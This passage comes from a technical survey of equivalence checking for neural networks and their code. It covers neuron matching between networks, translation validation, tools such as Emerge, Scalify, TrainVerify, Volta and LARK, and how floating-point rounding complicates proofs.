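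*Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) accounts for both symmetries of ReLU networks, rescaling and reordering units. Its method rescales each network's units to a standard form, then matches units between the two networks one layer at a time, starting from the first. If one network is a copy of the other with its units reordered, the method almost certainly finds the perfect match.

Independently trained networks are harder to match because a perfect match may not exist. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to align it with another without changing its function. They could then move in a straight line between the weights of two image classifiers, trained separately on small photographs, without the error rising. They also found a counterexample to the theory that reordering can always achieve this. According to *Model Merging*, mixtures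 of two networks can perform poorly even after a good match, because their units produce outputs of different sizes.

No published method appears to combine matching with equivalence verification. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) names three areas that study permutation symmetry: merging, low-error paths between networks, and models that take other networks' weights as input. Recent work on verification often avoids the matching problem. Fukuda and colleagues, for example, compare two runs of a single network, so each neuron corresponds to itself.

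Success in merging is weak evidence that matching would help a verifier. A merged network only has to be accurate on typical inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every input in a region. The matched weights may also still be too far apart for good difference bounds. Networks trained from different seeds may not be equivalent at all, and then no pairing can make an equivalence proof succeed. Matching looks most promising when a network has been reordered or rescaled and otherwise changed little, or when retraining has made a few units swap roles.

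Another option is to give neurons a fixed identity before training. Some designs set a different selection of each unit's weights to random constants and train only the rest, which encourages the same unit to learn the same feature every time. Bürgin and colleagues show that this can fail when the inputs are closely related. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel may recover the same information from neighbouring pixels and still take over another unit's role. A team would also have to choose such a design before training the old network.

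A bad match cannot produce a false proof, so any match is safe to try. The lock-step rule holds for any two units, whether or not they have similar roles. In the swapped example, the bounds [−4, 4] are useless but still contain the true difference, 0. A badly built product program can leave out part of a run, as the one with the `break` statement did, but a pairing that includes every unit once cannot, because both networks compute all their units on every input.

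A tool could therefore take a pairing from any heuristic, reorder the new network's neurons to match, and verify the result without trusting the heuristic. It could also analyse the networks separately and keep whichever bounds are tighter, so a bad match would only waste time. But these arguments assume exact arithmetic. On a real processor, reordering a layer also reorders the next layer's sums, which can change the rounding.

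## When the weights stay the same and only the code changes

Compilers, engineers and AI systems often rewrite the code that computes a network without changing its weights. They may fuse several operations into one, split the network across many chips, write a faster GPU kernel or build the computation into hardware. Methods for checking that programs are equivalent apply almost directly to these changes. Both versions use the same weights, so in exact arithmetic most of their intermediate values are equal. A tool can therefore prove parts of the two versions equal and leave them out of the rest of the check.

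### Checking each output of the compiler

In 1998, *Translation Validation*, by Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, proposed checking each run of a compiler instead of proving that the compiler is always correct. Compilers are large, and every new release would need a new proof. In their approach, a validator runs after every translation and tries to prove that the output correctly implements the source program. Each proof covers only one output, but it remains valid even if the compiler changes.

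According to *ForTress* (2026), a paper on translating Fortran into Python, Necula applied translation validation to an optimising compiler in 2000 by comparing programs before and after optimisation passes. A later validator for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, found many miscompilations, although it checks programs only up to a bound. SymDiff's study of the .NET compiler used a variant, mostly comparing the outputs of two compiler versions. The method also suits code written by language models, since nobody can prove in advance that a model will always write correct code.

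Checking equivalence is easier when neither version has loops. Gordin, Leviathan and Pnueli studied loop-free C programs in *Validating the Translation of an Industrial Optimizing Compiler*. Each version then amounts to a single function from starting states to final states, and the validator compares the two functions. Many networks have a similar form, called a computation graph, which is a fixed arrangement of operations on arrays of numbers (tensors).

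### Two forms of one matrix expression

The Transformers library contains reference implementations of many language models, and the vLLM library contains faster ones. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, built a tool called Emerge to compare them. In simplified form, part of their example from the model GPT-2 is

```
old:  h = layernorm(e);   y = addmm(b, h, W)      computes b + h·W
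new:  h = layernorm(e);   y = linear(h, V, b)     computes h·Vᵀ + b
```

The new version stores the weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so V is the transpose of W. For instance, take h = (1, 2), b = (10, 20) and

```
W = | 3  5 |        V = | 3  4 |
    | 4  6 |            | 5  6 |
```

Both versions then return (21, 37).

Both versions apply `layernorm` to the same input e. A tool can treat it as an uninterpreted function and conclude by congruence that h is the same in both. Congruence cannot relate `addmm` to `linear`, because they are different symbols. For that the tool needs a rewrite rule:

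```
linear(a, transpose(C), b)  =  addmm(b, a, C)
```

With a = h and C = W, the rule shows that y is the same in both versions. If both versions then apply the same operator to y, the results are also equal, again by congruence.

Emerge stores these equalities in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. When two groups merge, Emerge also merges any operators whose arguments have become equal. Proofs therefore spread from the inputs to the outputs, much as RVT works up a call graph.

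Some rules hold only under a condition. For example, GPT-2 splits one tensor into three parts, and the old version of the code may split it into parts of width 512 while the new one splits it into three equal parts. The results are the same if the tensor is 1,536 wide. If it were 1,200 wide, the old version would produce parts of width 512, 512 and 176, and the new one would produce three parts of width 400.

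Emerge finds its own rules by running both versions on the same input, looking for intermediate values that match to within a tolerance of 0.01, and proposing a rule that would explain each match. It then tries to prove each rule with an SMT solver. The solver cannot analyze the internals of fused kernels, such as those for attention (the step in which a language model combines information from different words), so Emerge tests rules involving these kernels on random inputs instead. Across five models it used 86 rules, of which it proved 64 and only tested 22, so its findings of equivalence rest partly on testing.

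The search also found mistakes that produce no error message. Both libraries ignored a setting for scaling attention scores when the user selected certain faster implementations of attention. vLLM also lacked a correction that the first Qwen model applies to long inputs.

### Splitting a model across chips

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers divide their tensors among many. Here is a sum of two products on two chips:

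```
old:          y = x1*w1 + x2*w2
new, chip A:  p = x1*w1
new, chip B:  q = x2*w2
new, both:    y = p + q
```

The last step is an all-reduce, in which the chips exchange their partial results and add them. Before that step, neither chip holds a value equal to y, so congruence doesn't help. The tool needs the relation y = p + q, which works like a mutual summary in SymDiff. If the programmer forgets the all-reduce, each chip continues with only its own partial result, and the program runs normally but gives wrong answers.

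*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that tracks such relations. Scalify uses one rule to derive that the chips hold partial sums and another to derive that an all-reduce turns these into the full sum. It cuts the graph at layer boundaries and reuses its results for identical layers. Its running time grows with the number of layers but not with the size of the tensors.

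The team wrote these rules by hand, and a wrong rule could lead to a false proof. Tools such as *TensorRight* (2025) address this risk by verifying the rewrite rules for tensor graphs.

In *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the new version is a plan for training a model on thousands of GPUs, including the backward pass that computes how to adjust the weights. The tool represents each tensor element as a symbol and uses the solver Z3 to compare the plan with a single-device version, one stage at a time. Full-size tensors would need too many symbols, so TrainVerify shrinks them first. Shrinking them is safe because the operators repeat the same calculation at every position. Lu and colleagues prove that if two such calculations agree on suitable small tensors, they agree on large ones.

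| | Emerge | Scalify | TrainVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Transformers | One device | One device |
| New version | vLLM | 32 processor cores | Up to 8,192 GPUs |
| Largest model | Mistral, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion |
| Time for that model | 350 seconds | 2 min 37 s | 9 hours |
| Known bugs detected | 10 of 13 | 17 of 19 | 14 of 14 |
| New faults found | 8 | 5 | 3 kinds |

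Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on the Llama model with 405 billion weights, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. Scalify is still much faster, but it checked code that only runs a trained model on 32 cores, while TrainVerify checked a full training step for 8,192 GPUs.

The new faults that TrainVerify found were in nnScaler, the framework that generates the plans. Under some plans, nnScaler divided a text among several GPUs but did not divide the table of position codes to match. Each GPU then processed its piece as if it were the beginning of the text.

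### Inside a GPU kernel

Scalify and TrainVerify assume that each operator's implementation matches its definition. To check the kernel that implements an operator, a tool must handle thousands of threads. Chaki and colleagues' first rule for multi-threaded programs let other threads write anything at any time. Tools for kernels instead prove that there are no data races. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a location that another thread uses before the next barrier, a point where threads wait for each other. Without races, the order in which the threads run does not affect the result, so the tool can execute them one after another.

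Driscoll and colleagues do this symbolically in their tool Volta, which obtains a formula for each output and compares the formulas. One of their examples is softmax, which has a direct form and a faster one that subtracts the largest score. With two scores and m as the larger, the first output is

```
old:  e^x1 / (e^x1 + e^x2)
new:  e^(x1 − m) / (e^(x1 − m) + e^(x2 − m))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the new formula by e^m gives the old one. This proof depends on the rule e^(a + b) = e^a · e^b, so the exponential can't be an uninterpreted function. Volta therefore puts both formulas into a standard form that takes such rules into account.

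Volta took less than three minutes for each pair of kernels, including several for attention. It also verified a convolution kernel written by a language model, and this kernel ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. It found data races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding up numbers quickly. These three rely on groups of threads staying in step, which NVIDIA no longer guarantees. Volta requires fixed tensor sizes and branches that do not depend on the data. It also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes that the others behave the same way.

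*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) has language models write the proofs and uses the proof checker Lean to verify every step, so a model's mistake cannot produce a false proof. With GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 simple kernels, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it verified all five kernels that fuse several operations. It also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a fault.

They then tried ten kernels from widely used open-source projects. LARK verified nine and found a data race in the tenth, where one thread reads a value that another is writing. The reading thread then discards the value, so the race is harmless and no test of the outputs would reveal it, but LARK rejects every race. To fit the kernels into LARK, the researchers had to change nine of the ten in small ways that could affect behaviour, such as treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. The proofs apply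 to the changed versions. They also depend on a mathematical model of the GPU, which the researchers compared with real hardware but could not prove correct.

### From PyTorch to logic gates

A hardware designer may turn part of a network into a circuit. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a PyTorch program directly with such a circuit. The tool translates both into a common form and uses a solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ.

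They tested it on the dot product of two vectors, each with two 8-bit integers. The old version was PyTorch's `dot` function, and the new one was a circuit of logic gates that a synthesis program had generated from a hand-written design. With 8-bit outputs, the solver proved the two equivalent for every input. When they widened the outputs to 32 bits, the solver found a mismatch.

They traced the mismatch to sign extension in the circuit. Sign extension widens a number by filling the new positions with copies of its leftmost bit, which preserves negative values. For example, widening the eight bits 11001000 with zeros gives 200, but widening them with sign extension gives −56. The last eight bits are the same either way, so this kind of difference appears only in outputs wider than 8 bits.

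The example shows that one tool can work all the way from PyTorch to gates, but its vectors have only two elements, and Zhu and colleagues report no running times. The example also uses integers, which avoid rounding, the main difficulty with most network code.

### When the order of addition matters

Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. This gives

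```
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1   =  1
100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1)  =  0
```

In the second line, the computer cannot store −99,999,999 exactly, so it rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. The reference code adds the numbers in a list one by one, but in a GPU kernel, one thread may add the first half while another adds the second half.

Rounding also undermines congruence, because if an early sum differs in its last digit, every later operator receives slightly different arguments, as in a quantized network. All the tools for graphs and kernels described so far avoid this by reasoning about real numbers, where the order of addition doesn't matter.

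Reasoning over the reals also exposes bugs that tests with a tolerance can miss. In an example from Driscoll and colleagues, an optimisation that leaves out a clipping step may pass such a test even though it lowers the model's overall accuracy. A proof of equivalence over the reals would fail because the formulas with and without clipping differ.

A proof over the reals does not cover overflow, however. In the softmax example, suppose both scores are 100. The number e^100 is too large for 32-bit arithmetic, so the old version divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, the code for an invalid result. The new version correctly returns 1/2. This edit removes a failure, but the same proof would also accept the reverse edit, which introduces the failure.

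Another response is to bound the rounding error. A standard result says that when a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

```
(n − 1) · u · (|a1| + ... + |an|)
```

where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. Two orders can therefore differ by at most twice this amount. In the example with 100 million, the bound on each sum is about 24, although the actual error is 0 in one order and 1 in the other. Later layers can enlarge the difference, so a proof for a whole network would need the Lipschitz constants or lock-step difference bounds that tools use for quantized networks. The result would be a form of epsilon-equivalence.

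None of the tools above proves such a bound. LARK instead runs the kernel on a GPU, compares its output with PyTorch's and reports the tolerance next to the proof. This is reasonable because the proof covers the logic on every input, so the test only has to cover rounding and overflow. However, the test can still miss an input such as the one that breaks softmax.

Many teams have only tests to check whether new code behaves like the old. *AdNanny* (2026), which presents a language model for advertising, describes rebuilding the software for training DeepSeek models. The new software was accepted partly because benchmark scores were close, for example 86.62% and 87.26% on a set of programming problems. Singh's comparisons of compressed models suggest caution, since a model's answers can change even when its score stays the same.

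The strictest response requires every bit of the output to match. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove equivalence for 32-bit floating-point numbers instead of real numbers. They treat the exponential as an uninterpreted function, so the proof succeeds only if both versions apply it to the same arguments. This avoids any assumption about how the hardware rounds the exponential, as long as both versions use the same routine.

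Their method catches differences that do not exist in real-number arithmetic. One generated kernel computed ReLU by returning 0 if y < 0 and y otherwise. Floating-point arithmetic has a separate negative zero, which is not less than 0, so when y was negative zero the kernel returned it instead of the ordinary zero the specification required. This matters if a later step divides by the result, because 1 divided by negative zero is minus infinity. Another kernel used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the specification propagated it.

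Claude Opus 5 produced a kernel with a proof of equivalence for each of 30 problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so for 18 of them. Each proof covers a sequential version of the kernel. A separate tool checks the original kernel for races and invalid memory accesses, and only 22 of Opus's kernels passed those checks too.

Bitwise equality is too strict for most fast kernels. Browne and colleagues' specification of a matrix product fixes the order of the additions, so a kernel that divides a sum among several threads would generally fail. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. Bitwise equality does suit code that only moves numbers, because no rounding occurs. *GenTT* (2025), for example, generates code that rearranges the dimensions of a tensor, and its tests accept only outputs that match the reference exactly.
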